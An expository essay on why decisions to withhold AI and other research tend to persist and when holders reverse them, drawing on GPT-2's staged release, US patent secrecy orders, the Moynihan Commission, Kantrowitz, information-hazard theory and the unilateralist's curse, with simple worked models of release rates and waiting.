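# Why secrecy decisions in AI research tend to last, and when they are reversed

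## What a secrecy decision is and how to tell whether it was reversed

A secrecy decision is a choice not to publish a research result, method, model or dataset that one holds. In AI research, the holder usually gives the risk of harm as the reason. Secrecy decisions can last for months or for decades. OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it nine months later. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that US agencies keep thousands of patent applications under secrecy orders, which bar inventors from disclosing their inventions, and renew most of those orders year after year.

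The comparison is rough. OpenAI was deciding about its own model with the press watching, whereas the great majority of secrecy orders apply to government inventors or people working under a government contract (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Still, judging whether secrecy tends to last requires deciding how to count both cases, and for that we need to define some terms.

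### What a holder can withhold

An information hazard, or infohazard, is true information whose spread may cause harm or help someone cause it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Biologists have long used the term "dual-use" for research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much AI research is dual-use, so the label alone is not enough to decide what to publish.

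A research project usually has several parts that can be released or withheld separately. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, listed these parts: a program anyone can run, the source code, the training data, the trained model, a paper in more or less detail, and the idea of a harmful use. Each helps a different kind of wrongdoer. A finished voice-cloning program helps a scammer with no technical skill. Code and data help someone who can program but could not have done the research, and publicity about voice cloning helps a scammer who had not thought of using it.

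A laboratory can therefore publish the paper and withhold the model, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2. It can also offer structured access, in which people use the model through a controlled service without receiving a copy (*Structured access*, 2022). The most open of these options is open weights, where the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

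The existence of the work can be a secret too. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) borrows a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private law. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her, but not what the boss said there, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

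In early December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The disclosure made the secret shallower, but the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Government officials formally classify information by marking it as secret and declassify it by removing the marking. Classification creep is the spread of secrecy to more information, or to higher levels, than its purpose requires.

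### Withholding a result and pausing the research

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed pause on a kind of research, whereas a ban on publishing lets the research continue. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, discuss the choice not to pursue a line of research separately from limits on release, and compare it to the vetting of medical studies by boards before the studies begin. They suggest that early vetting might threaten openness less than limits on release do, but concede that it is hard to do when so much AI research produces general capabilities.

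Both kinds of restriction were in use in late 2026. US officials, alarmed by AI models' fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, asked the leading laboratories to pause that research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the talks had stayed secret for months, but could not say whether every laboratory complied. A day later, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, citing two people familiar with the matter. Google had stopped in November and, according to one of the two people, Anthropic had stopped in October.

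The difference between a publication ban and a moratorium matters most when the restriction ends. Lifting a publication ban allows the release of a finished result, but lifting a moratorium only allows research to resume, and there may be no result yet to release or leak. Resuming research and releasing a result should therefore be counted separately.

### How secrecy ends, and which endings count

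A withheld item can meet six fates, though renewal and neglect are strictly ways of not ending.

| Ending | What happens | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Release by decision | The holder publishes what it had withheld | Yes |
| Partial release | The holder publishes some of it, or opens a controlled service | Only for the part made public |
| Leak | Someone makes it public against the holder's wishes | No |
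| Discovery by someone else | Another group finds the same thing on its own | No |
| Renewal | The holder decides again and keeps the secret | No |
| Neglect | Nobody decides again, and the secret stays | No |

A reversal is a later decision by the holder to release what it withheld. The holder is whoever has the power to lift the restriction. Under a patent secrecy order, the holder is the government agency that decides whether the inventor may disclose the invention.

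This narrow definition gives a much lower rate of reversal than counting every secret that ends. Suppose that holders withhold 100 results, and that ten years later they have published 10, another 30 have come out through leaks or rival discoveries, and 60 are still secret. The public has learned 40% of the results, but the holders have reversed only 10% of their decisions. The lower figure is the right one for a question about decisions, because a leak is no evidence that the holder would ever have changed its mind. However, the definition leaves out a holder who planned to publish next month if a rival publishes the result this week.

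Holders also publish because someone else published first. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a release "evented" when the holder waits for an outside event, such as another group replicating the technology. This still counts as a reversal because the holder decided to publish, even though an outside event prompted the decision. A review trigger is a date, event or person that forces the holder to decide again. Ovadya and Whittlestone's list also includes a fixed release date and a fresh risk assessment at set intervals, such as every two months.

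An organization's motives for releasing what it had withheld can be hard to separate, even when it explains the decision. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could replicate such models without its help. But it described the release as the last step of its original plan.

That plan was a staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, with time between steps to look for misuse. The developer can also start with less revealing material and release more revealing material later. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with papers and an outline of the architecture, then opening a service for using the model, and publishing the weights last. A developer that stops after opening the service has released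 the model only in part, and the weights still count as withheld.

Entrenchment means that a withholding decision stays in force without fresh evidence that it is still needed. It can happen through renewal as well as neglect, though the two are easy to tell apart on paper. A US secrecy order lasts one year, and an agency can extend it by up to a year at a time by giving notice that the national interest still requires it, according to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025). Somebody therefore makes a decision every year, but may not look at any new evidence. An order renewed by rote is as entrenched as one that was forgotten, but an order renewed after a real look at the risk is not entrenched. Outsiders who see only the number of renewals cannot tell which kind they were.

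### The item, the organisation and the field

The discussion so far has been about decisions on single items. An organisation also has a policy on what it releases, and a field has a publication norm, which is what its members consider normal to publish.

AI research has had a strong norm of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash when *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched as a closed-access journal. They also observe that practice was never as open as the norm, because few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, or enough detail for others to replicate the work easily. Their reasons for withholding these were often practical or commercial. By 2019, Google had stated a policy of reviewing its research for potential abuse before releasing it.

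Attempts to change the norm for the whole field followed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked whether institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour such reviews. The same year, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* recommended ways to publish responsibly and pointed to biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields that already had procedures for high-risk findings.

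A laboratory can release something it had withheld even as the norm moves towards secrecy. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it hoped the staged release would serve as a test case for developers of future powerful models. GPT-2 was now open, but if other laboratories adopted staged release, the default for powerful models would shift from publishing at once to publishing after a delay. More generally, a laboratory could release every model within a year of withholding it and still hold back a larger share of its new work each year. A list of reversed decisions would look reassuring but would not show that increase.

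### The release rate

Where there are many withheld items, a rate is more informative than a list. The release rate for a year is

h = R / N

where N is the number of items withheld at the start of the year and R is the number of those that the holder releases during it. If h is the same every year and for every item, the average item stays secret for 1/h years. The reasoning is short. An item comes out in year k only if it survived the k − 1 years before, so the chance of release in exactly that year is h(1 − h)^(k−1), and the average of k under those chances works out at 1/h. A rate of 20% a year means an average of five years in secret, and a rate of 1% means a century.

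Patent secrecy orders are one of the few cases with published figures. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,155 orders in effect at the start of fiscal year 2024, of which the government rescinded 40 during the year. That is a rate of 0.65%, and dividing one by the rate gives an average life of about 154 years. Pooling fiscal years 2021 to 2024 gives 0.30% a year and about 330 years. In 2021 alone there were no rescissions, so the same calculation gives no finite life. These lifetimes show how rare rescission was at the pace of those years. They are not forecasts, since the law behind the orders dates only from 1951. Secrecy can also grow overall while the rescission rate rises. The 40 rescissions in 2024 were the most in five years, but the government also imposed 356 new orders, and the total rose to 6,471.

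Assuming a constant release rate can make secrecy decisions look far more reversible than they are when some items will never be released. Suppose a holder has 1,000 withheld items, will never release half of them, and each year releases 20% of what remains of the other half. In the first year 100 items are released, a rate of 10%, which would imply that items stay secret for ten years on average if the rate were constant. By the tenth year the rate has fallen to about 2.4%, because most of the remaining items will never be released.

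The formula also misses quick reversals. GPT-2 was not yet being withheld on 1 January 2019 and was no longer being withheld by 31 December, so it appears in neither R nor N. For a handful of AI models, it is better to give the dates for each one.

### Secrets that nobody can count

All of this requires a list of withheld items, but outsiders can't list the deepest secrets because they don't know those secrets exist. Someone compiling AI secrecy decisions in October 2026, for example, would have left out the cryptography pauses, which were not yet public. Unknown secrets are also harder to get reviewed. Unredacted (2010), the blog of the National Security Archive, noted in discussing Pozen's article that people can request a document under freedom-of-information law far more easily when they know it exists. Outsiders can also miss releases. Aftergood (2015), in *Patents Awarded to Formerly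 Secret Inventions*, could name three inventions that had emerged from secrecy, one of them filed in 1989, because the patent office had answered a freedom-of-information request.

Famous cases are a poor sample for a related reason. Critics, journalists and outside researchers all pressed OpenAI about its GPT-2 decision, and that kind of attention triggers reviews. A collection of well-known disputes will therefore probably overstate how often holders change their minds.

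Counting the results that are secret on a given day also creates a bias in the other direction, toward decisions that last. Suppose that every year laboratories hold back 90 results for one month each and 10 results for thirty years each. Nine in ten decisions end within a month, but after thirty years, someone who counts the secret results on a given day will find about 300 of the long-held ones and only seven or eight of the brief ones. Official totals of secrecy orders in effect are counts of this kind, so they have the same bias.

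A register would help with both problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure for safety studies. At one level, researchers share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders. At another, they immediately publish that they are withholding material and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist. Outsiders could then count the restriction and ask about it later.

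### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for what happens to withheld work. The first is that secrecy sustains itself. Withholding shuts out the people who could show that it is no longer needed, so the decision stays in force by default. The second is that withholding is a precaution that keeps both options open, because a holder can publish later but cannot take back what it has published. The third is that competition keeps research closed, with laboratories holding back mainly what rivals could use and able to cite possible harm to hide that motive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) described this danger as a "loophole" for protecting financial and other interests.

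## The view that secrecy sustains itself

The argument that secrecy sustains itself is older than AI research and comes mostly from people who studied or worked for governments. The best-known American version is from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), the Commission predicted that the US classification system "will perpetuate itself absent outside intervention."

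### Weber, Kantrowitz and Moynihan

The Commission opened its hearings with the work of the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber argued that officials keep their knowledge and intentions secret to increase their advantage over outsiders, including parliament. He accepted that some fields need secrecy, but thought officials kept far more secret than that because it gave them power. In the translation Harper's published in *Weber* (2009), he calls the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy" and adds that bureaucrats defend nothing else so fanatically.

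Weber explains why officials want secrets, and the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, who had chaired the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, tried to explain why their mistakes survive. His essay "The Weapon of Openness" (1989) distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. He argued that in open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. A secret project has few critics, and they work for the people they would embarrass, so the dispute becomes a political fight.

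Kantrowitz was writing about technical decisions in weapons programmes, but a secrecy decision can be a cherished error too. People who declared a result too dangerous to publish have a reason not to check whether they were right, because if they were wrong, they delayed other people's work for nothing.

Moynihan treated secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than how they behave. The government publishes ordinary regulations, so people can object or sue, but nobody can object to a secrecy rule without knowing that it exists. In his *Chairman's Foreword* to the Commission's report, he concluded that organisations with a culture of secrecy will classify "as much as possible, and for as long as possible."

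These writers and the evidence they collected point to six mechanisms that could keep information secret after the reason for secrecy has gone.

### Unequal blame

An official may lose a job for releasing something harmful but will probably face no consequences for keeping a harmless secret. *A Culture of Secrecy*, a chapter of the Commission's history, describes how a House subcommittee under Representative John Moss examined this imbalance in the 1950s. The subcommittee noted that officials faced discipline for failing to classify a secret, but it could not find one whom an agency had disciplined for classifying something that should have been public. A Defense Department committee at the time also found that officials tended to "play it safe" and classify too much. It called for a determined attack on the habit but proposed no penalties.

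The imbalance continued after both inquiries. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits to disciplining service members who mishandled classified documents, sometimes by accident, but never anyone for classifying too much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a result has a 2% chance of causing a harm worth 100 and brings the public a benefit worth 5. The expected harm is 2, so the public would gain 3 on average. But the official who decides would take the full blame for any harm and feel only a tenth of the benefit lost by withholding, which is 0.5. Since 2 is more than 0.5, the official has an incentive to withhold the result.

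| | Cost to the public | Cost to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Release (expected harm) | 2 | 2 |
| Withhold (benefit lost) | 5 | 0.5 |

The official is better off withholding the result, even though the public would be better off if it were released. The official would release it only if the benefit rose above 20 or the chance of harm fell below 0.5%.

An official who is asked again next year would give the same answer, because nothing in the table depends on how long the result has been secret. An annual review does not help if the reviewer faces the same question with the same incentives.

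The official may eventually release a result if its danger fades. If the chance of harm halves every year and the benefit stays at 5, the official's expected loss from release falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the result is released in the third year. But old results also become less useful. If the benefit halves every year too, the official compares an expected loss of 1 with a personal gain of 0.25, then 0.5 with 0.125, and never releases the result, even though the public would have gained from release every year.

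Changing the incentives can change the decision. In the example, the official would choose release if they bore more than 40% of the loss from withholding instead of 10%. The Bulwark's contributor worked in Afghanistan for an agency that rated its staff on writing reports at the lowest possible classification level, so that allied forces could read them, and the contributor wrote them that way.

### Renewal by default

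A file stays secret unless someone does the work of releasing it, which means finding it, reading it, consulting anyone else with a stake in it and signing a form. The Commission thought agencies would always have better things to do than review information that might be half a century old, and it only partly blamed them for this.

Secrecy can therefore continue after the emergency that justified it. When J. Robert Oppenheimer introduced formal secrecy rules at Los Alamos in 1943, he promised to make them as light a burden as possible. *Secrecy versus Openness*, a talk on the history of secrecy in physics, quotes his colleague Edward Teller's recollection in 1981 that classification continued after the war, "whether it worked or failed." In his *Testimony* to the Senate, Moynihan (1997) reported that the diplomat George Kennan traced much of American secrecy to the effort to penetrate Stalin's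 Soviet Union, and observed that the secrecy system remained largely intact after that adversary had disappeared.

Moynihan's favourite case was VENONA, an Army project that began decoding Soviet spies' messages in 1946. A clerk on the American side told the Soviets about it in 1948, and from 1949 the Soviet agent Kim Philby received summaries of the translations through his post at the British mission in Washington. The Soviets changed their codes. The US government still kept the messages from the public until the 1990s, while Americans argued bitterly over who had been a spy.

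Official historians of VENONA judged that secrecy in the early years was "not illogical". The Korean War was under way, and military leaders probably thought any advantage in code-breaking too valuable to give up, even one that Moscow knew about. That may explain the secrecy in 1951, but it is much harder to find a reason for it in 1981, when the project had already closed.

Reviewing a document again can also lead to more secrecy. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, had his journal cleared with almost no cuts before he left office. According to Weinstein's *The Cult of Secrecy*, when government classifiers returned it to him some years later, they had removed many passages. Much of the removed material was already public, and one passage was about taking his children trick-or-treating.

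### The loss of outsiders

People who could show that a secret is harmless often don't have access to it. An official can claim that anyone with the insiders' information would agree with them, and outsiders can't check. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US system, describes this claim as a common rationale for limiting debate.

Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Critics said that an enemy could defeat it with decoys that looked like warheads. The government had classified the research needed to check this claim, so the public was left with rival authorities who interpreted secret information differently. Kantrowitz agreed that designs for actual decoys should stay secret, but he wanted people with no access to the secret programme to do unclassified research on the underlying science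 and be free to publish it. He took the idea from academic cryptography, where outsiders had done useful work despite objections from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency.

Access to secret information may not be enough to reverse secrecy, though. In 1970 a Defense Department task force with such access, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, studied the classification of scientific and technical information. It concluded that such secrets were unlikely to last five years, and that rivals might well learn them within one. It thought the government could classify up to 90% less and recommended automatic release, in most cases after one to five years. The task force had no power to make anyone act on its recommendation, and nothing came of it.

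### Secrets that protect other secrets

When Gregory Treverton was vice chair of the National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, his entire daily schedule was always marked "Secret". He eventually learned that this was because he might have an appointment with an undercover CIA officer, whose name was secret, though such meetings were rare.

The same effect occurs when new research builds on withheld work. Suppose a laboratory withholds a training method and then uses it in a more powerful system. Publishing the method would now also reveal something about the new system, so the laboratory has a second reason to withhold it, even if the method is no longer dangerous in itself. A later system built on that one would add another reason. The date at which release looks safe can keep getting later for as long as the research succeeds.

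Government officials can classify a document because it draws on one that is already classified. In 1995, they made about 17 of these derivative Top Secret designations for every original one. Anyone who wants to release an original document has to consider what it would reveal about the documents that draw on it, which can help keep it secret.

### Staff and budgets

Some people's jobs, status or funding depend on secrecy. Kantrowitz wrote that for many insiders, access to classified information is the main source of their power, and that access to deeper secrets brings higher status. Project leaders also have budgets to protect, and publishing a project's technical weaknesses could put its funding at risk.

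Moynihan described the government as a market in which agencies hold on to secrets until they can trade them for something. He called secrets "organizational assets" in his 1998 book *Secrecy* (quoted in the newsletter of AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, 1999). On this view, an agency gives up something valuable whenever it publishes a secret, even one with no remaining military use.

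Representative Larry Combest, the Commission's vice chairman, was less enthusiastic about openness than Moynihan. He stressed the government's duty to protect its informants and warned against hasty bulk declassification. But in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he still blamed part of the public's loss of respect for the system on "self-perpetuating bureaucracy."

VENONA is again an example, though an ambiguous one. The Army and the FBI did not tell the CIA about the project until 1952. Moynihan's foreword presents this as agencies drawing power from secrets. But the decoded messages also indicated that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, which was a good reason for caution. An outsider would have found it hard to tell the two motives apart, and perhaps the officials would have too.

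### Early benefits and late costs

Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. He argued that a new organisation in an emergency recruits people from open institutions, who are used to criticising each other's work and don't tolerate colleagues who use secrecy to get ahead. While those habits last, the organisation also has the advantage of surprise.

In Kantrowitz's view, the harm from secrecy comes later, as some people learn to use it to hide a failure or beat a rival office, others see that it worked, and the habit spreads. "Corruption is a progressive disease," he wrote. Meanwhile, the early successes have given secrecy a good reputation, so whoever decides whether to extend it is judging it by its record from before the damage. Kantrowitz was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a mature secrecy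 system. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support it.

### Which mechanisms apply to AI laboratories

Kantrowitz argued that the world would need much more openness in artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology than it had managed with nuclear weapons. But he and Moynihan based their arguments on government agencies, and AI companies are a different kind of organisation.

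Secrecy can be renewed by default without a bureaucracy, and this tendency may be stronger in a laboratory than in government. Patent secrecy orders come up for renewal every year, but a laboratory that shelves a paper often has no date for reconsidering the decision. The author moves to another project or company, and eventually nobody remembers what the concern was.

The chaining of secrets also carries over to AI research, since developers reuse methods from one generation of models in the next. The loss of outsiders does too, although structured access can reduce it by letting outside researchers test a withheld model. Structured access doesn't help them study a method that the laboratory has never mentioned.

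The argument about unequal blame applies partly to AI laboratories. A laboratory whose model helps a criminal can expect to be named in the news, while one that withholds a harmless model can usually expect less trouble. But withholding also loses companies sales and researchers publications, so people in a laboratory may feel much more than a tenth of the total loss. This depends on what they withhold, since a company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights and methods secret bears little of the resulting loss.

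The argument that staff and budgets sustain secrecy depends most on bureaucracy. AI companies employ security staff, but few people's careers depend on old results staying secret. Weber wrote that an official loses nothing from an error in government statistics, while a firm loses money from its errors. But he also thought secrets were safer in a firm's books than in government files, so he would not have expected companies to be more open.

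The leading AI companies are too young to provide much evidence about harms from secrecy that build slowly. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Kantrowitz would probably have attributed their early successes to the open research culture from which they hired.

### Does secrecy corrupt organisations?

Kantrowitz claimed that secrecy persists and, separately, that it corrupts the people and organisations that practise it, doing more damage over time. There is little evidence that the damage grows.

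His essay discusses missile defence and cryptography but never compares secret projects with open ones, or old secret agencies with new ones. He did warn that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness. Later critics have added individual cases. The Intercept (2015) published an argument that secrecy lets dull and corrupt officials rise by hiding their mistakes. Its example was Dusty Foggo, who became executive director of the CIA. One career shows that this can happen, but not that it happens more often in secret agencies than in open ones.

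In a reply to Kantrowitz, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis agrees that secrecy tends to make an organisation worse at finding the truth and more prone to corruption, but he doubts that these problems get steadily worse. If the harm stays roughly constant, an agency can reasonably keep its secrecy for as long as the benefits are greater. Secrecy is certain to do more harm than good eventually only if the harm keeps growing.

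Lewis pointed out that the NSA, many defence contractors and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have done secret technical work for decades. He saw no dramatic decline in their work between the 1950s and the 1980s. He acknowledged that larger budgets might have hidden a decline, but thought that people who allege one should have to show it. That seems right, although secrecy makes decline unusually hard to show. Secret agencies have every reason to hide their failures, so the public record will tend to make them look better than they are.

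The classification system shows signs of decline. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists said it was in "disarray and dysfunction", and cited a government oversight report that agencies were making more errors as the volume of records awaiting review grew. But the Federation blamed the dysfunction on obsolete procedures and political abuse, including President Trump's assertion that every conversation with him was highly classified. Overload can also make the system worse without anyone in it becoming more corrupt.

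Private companies are also a problem for Kantrowitz's argument, because they routinely develop technology in secret and many do it well. Perhaps competition eliminates the firms that secrecy has made inefficient. Company projects also tend to be short and to end in a product that the public can judge. If these factors explain the companies' success, secrecy does the most damage when it lasts a long time and the organisation has no rivals, which describes the NSA better than an AI laboratory.

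### Secrecy can persist without corruption

Secrecy can persist even when officials are honest and competent. The official in the worked example is both, and is right about the odds, but still withholds the result every year. VENONA is a real example. Moynihan called the code-breakers legendary and praised their intellectual dedication, but the government kept their work secret for more than forty years after the Soviets learned of it.

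Corruption might even shorten the life of some secrets. The Commission found that officials routinely leaked classified information to win policy disputes, and it connected this with a loss of trust in the system. If people stop respecting secrecy, more secrets get out, though through leaks rather than reversals of the decision to keep them secret.

The best evidence against the view that secrecy persists comes from Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, his 1999 review of Moynihan's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, disputed the book's claim that the secrecy system showed no sign of receding. Agencies had just declassified 400 million pages in two years under an order from President Clinton. Most of the effort had come from within the executive branch, and much of the resistance had come from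 Congress, which Moynihan was counting on to pass a law limiting secrecy.

Aftergood also noticed that Moynihan's book mentioned several important releases without explaining how they came about. These included the VENONA messages, the CIA's internal report on the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the total size of the intelligence budget. Each release resulted from a long campaign by a public interest group, with a lawsuit or the threat of one.

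Moynihan's Commission could reply that these were outside interventions, which it had said the system needed. Such intervention can be hard to arrange, as the Commission's own proposals show. It recommended a law under which most secrets would lapse after ten years unless an agency showed a current risk. Twenty years later, a witness who had testified to the Commission told Congress, in testimony that Unredacted published, that most of its recommendations had never been carried out.

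But this reply makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. If a lawsuit, a commission and a presidential order all count as outside intervention, almost any release is consistent with it. To be testable, the claim would have to predict that items which nobody asks about, and which no rule brings up for review, stay secret far more often than similar items that someone is forced to re-examine.

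## The view that withholding is a precaution that can be undone

The case for withholding as a precaution is that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This matters most while nobody knows whether the result is dangerous.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release a technological hazard that nobody can recapture. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They note that information which clarifies the danger is therefore very valuable. Someone who withholds work for now hopes to get that information and then act on it.

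### What the theory of information hazards supports

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form they take. A data hazard is something specific, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public.

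Some kinds of information are easier to withhold than others. A biologist can withhold a sequence for ten years and then publish it. An idea is harder to keep secret, because a hint may be enough for others to work it out, and announcing that one is withholding something can be a hint. Conspicuous withholding can also draw attention that later publication can't undo. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

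Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms that true information can do without weighing them against its benefits, and it does not argue for secrecy. He thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, and that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish more. He ends by describing two opposed attitudes and endorses neither. One is to decide more deliberately which fields of knowledge to promote and which to impede. The other is to stay committed to free inquiry, partly because convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness. His theory establishes that publishing the truth can do harm, but whether to wait depends on what would be gained and lost by waiting.

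### What waiting is worth

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A result has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case publishing it does damage worth 50. Otherwise publishing it is worth 10. The expected value of publishing now is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

The holder could instead wait a year and learn which kind of result it is. The delay costs 1, so a harmless result is then worth 9. A harmful result stays secret, which brings no gain and no loss. If the holder releases a harmless result with probability r, waiting is worth

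0.9 × r × 9 = 8.1r

Waiting is worth 8.1, about twice as much as publishing now, if the holder always releases harmless results (r = 1), and nothing if the holder never does. The two choices break even when r is 4/8.1, or about 0.49, so waiting is better only if a harmless result has at least a roughly even chance of being released.

That threshold moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Case | Publishing now | Waiting | Waiting wins if r exceeds |
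|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 8.1r | 0.49 |
| Harm of 80 | 1 | 8.1r | 0.12 |
| Harm of 20 | 7 | 8.1r | 0.86 |
| 50% chance that a rival publishes | 4 | 1.55 + 4.05r | 0.60 |

With a harm of 90, publishing now is worth nothing on average, and even permanent secrecy is no worse. The possibility that a rival will publish makes waiting less valuable. In the last row, another group has an even chance of publishing the same result at the end of the year, whatever the holder does. If it does, the public gets the late benefit and the full risk of harm, together worth 3.1. If the rival's chance of publishing is above 82%, waiting is worse than publishing now, even for a holder who is certain to follow through.

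Waiting is also only useful if the holder learns something in the meantime. If a year passes without new evidence, publishing then carries the same risk for a smaller benefit, and its expected value is 3.1 instead of 4. Withholding a result without investigating it is therefore worse than publishing at once, at least with the original numbers.

Secrecy can last more than a year. Suppose the holder learns the truth in the first year, each further year of delay adds another 1 to the loss, and the holder releases harmless results at a constant yearly rate. Waiting is then better than publishing only if that rate is above about 14%, far more than the 0.65% rate for US patent secrecy orders in fiscal year 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of those orders presumably cover inventions that really are dangerous, and different invented numbers would give a different threshold.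 But the gap is large enough to show that the precautionary argument depends on holders releasing harmless results fairly often. If the incentives against release are as strong as Moynihan and Kantrowitz believed, r is close to zero and the option to publish later is worth very little.

### When any one holder can publish

Several groups often hold the same result, and they may disagree about its risks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the most optimistic of them then decides for everyone. In their model, N people each estimate the value V of an action. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is

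1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that publishing has a true value of −1, that each holder's estimate of this value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and that holders publish if their estimate is above zero. A single holder publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though everyone in the model wants what is best for the public and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. One holder is enough to publish, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

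The problem is worse for actions that people can't undo, so it is especially bad for publication. A result stays secret only as long as everyone who has it withholds it, and once one of them publishes, the others can't make it secret again.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that holders share their reasoning, set a higher threshold for acting, or defer to the group. In a version of the model where the true values of actions also vary around zero, the best threshold rises from 0 for a lone holder to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Voting also helps. With five holders and a true value of −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one favours publishing, but only a 3% chance that a majority does.

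In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether researchers' assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially bought pieces of DNA was an example of the unilateralist's curse. According to Esvelt, specialists already knew this was possible, but news coverage then spelled out the implications for everyone else. He thinks that if other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as publishing evidence that horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from.

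The curse also works in reverse, because when a release needs everybody's consent, the most worried person decides. Suppose releasing a withheld result has a true value of +1 and each of five reviewers can veto it. By the same arithmetic, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Declassification works this way when several agencies must all approve it. A rule that lets any member stop a hasty publication will also stop many justified ones, so the model supports group decisions more than it supports secrecy.

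Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues explain this record by suggesting that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scholars in the past deferred so much to authority that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. They make the reasonable guess that modern science, which rewards being first, has lost most of that restraint.

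### Disclosure that favours defenders

A holder can also release a result in a form that helps some people more than others. Lewis and colleagues recommend choosing the form that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The right form depends on who the bad actors are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know an easily discovered fact already, or soon will, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If the likely adversaries are numerous and unskilled, most of them might never find even an easily discovered fact on their own.

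People who hold sensitive details can check who is asking for them, or publish a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Esvelt's proposal for screening DNA orders goes further by having companies compare each order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. The experts who compiled the list would not know which sequences the others had added. Defenders could then use the list without anyone publishing it.

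Withholding can also hurt defenders. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. A journal let them publish without the genetic sequence on the grounds that no antidote existed, but this meant fewer laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin differed less from known types than first reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. In the worked example's terms, withholding the sequence made waiting less likely to reveal the truth.

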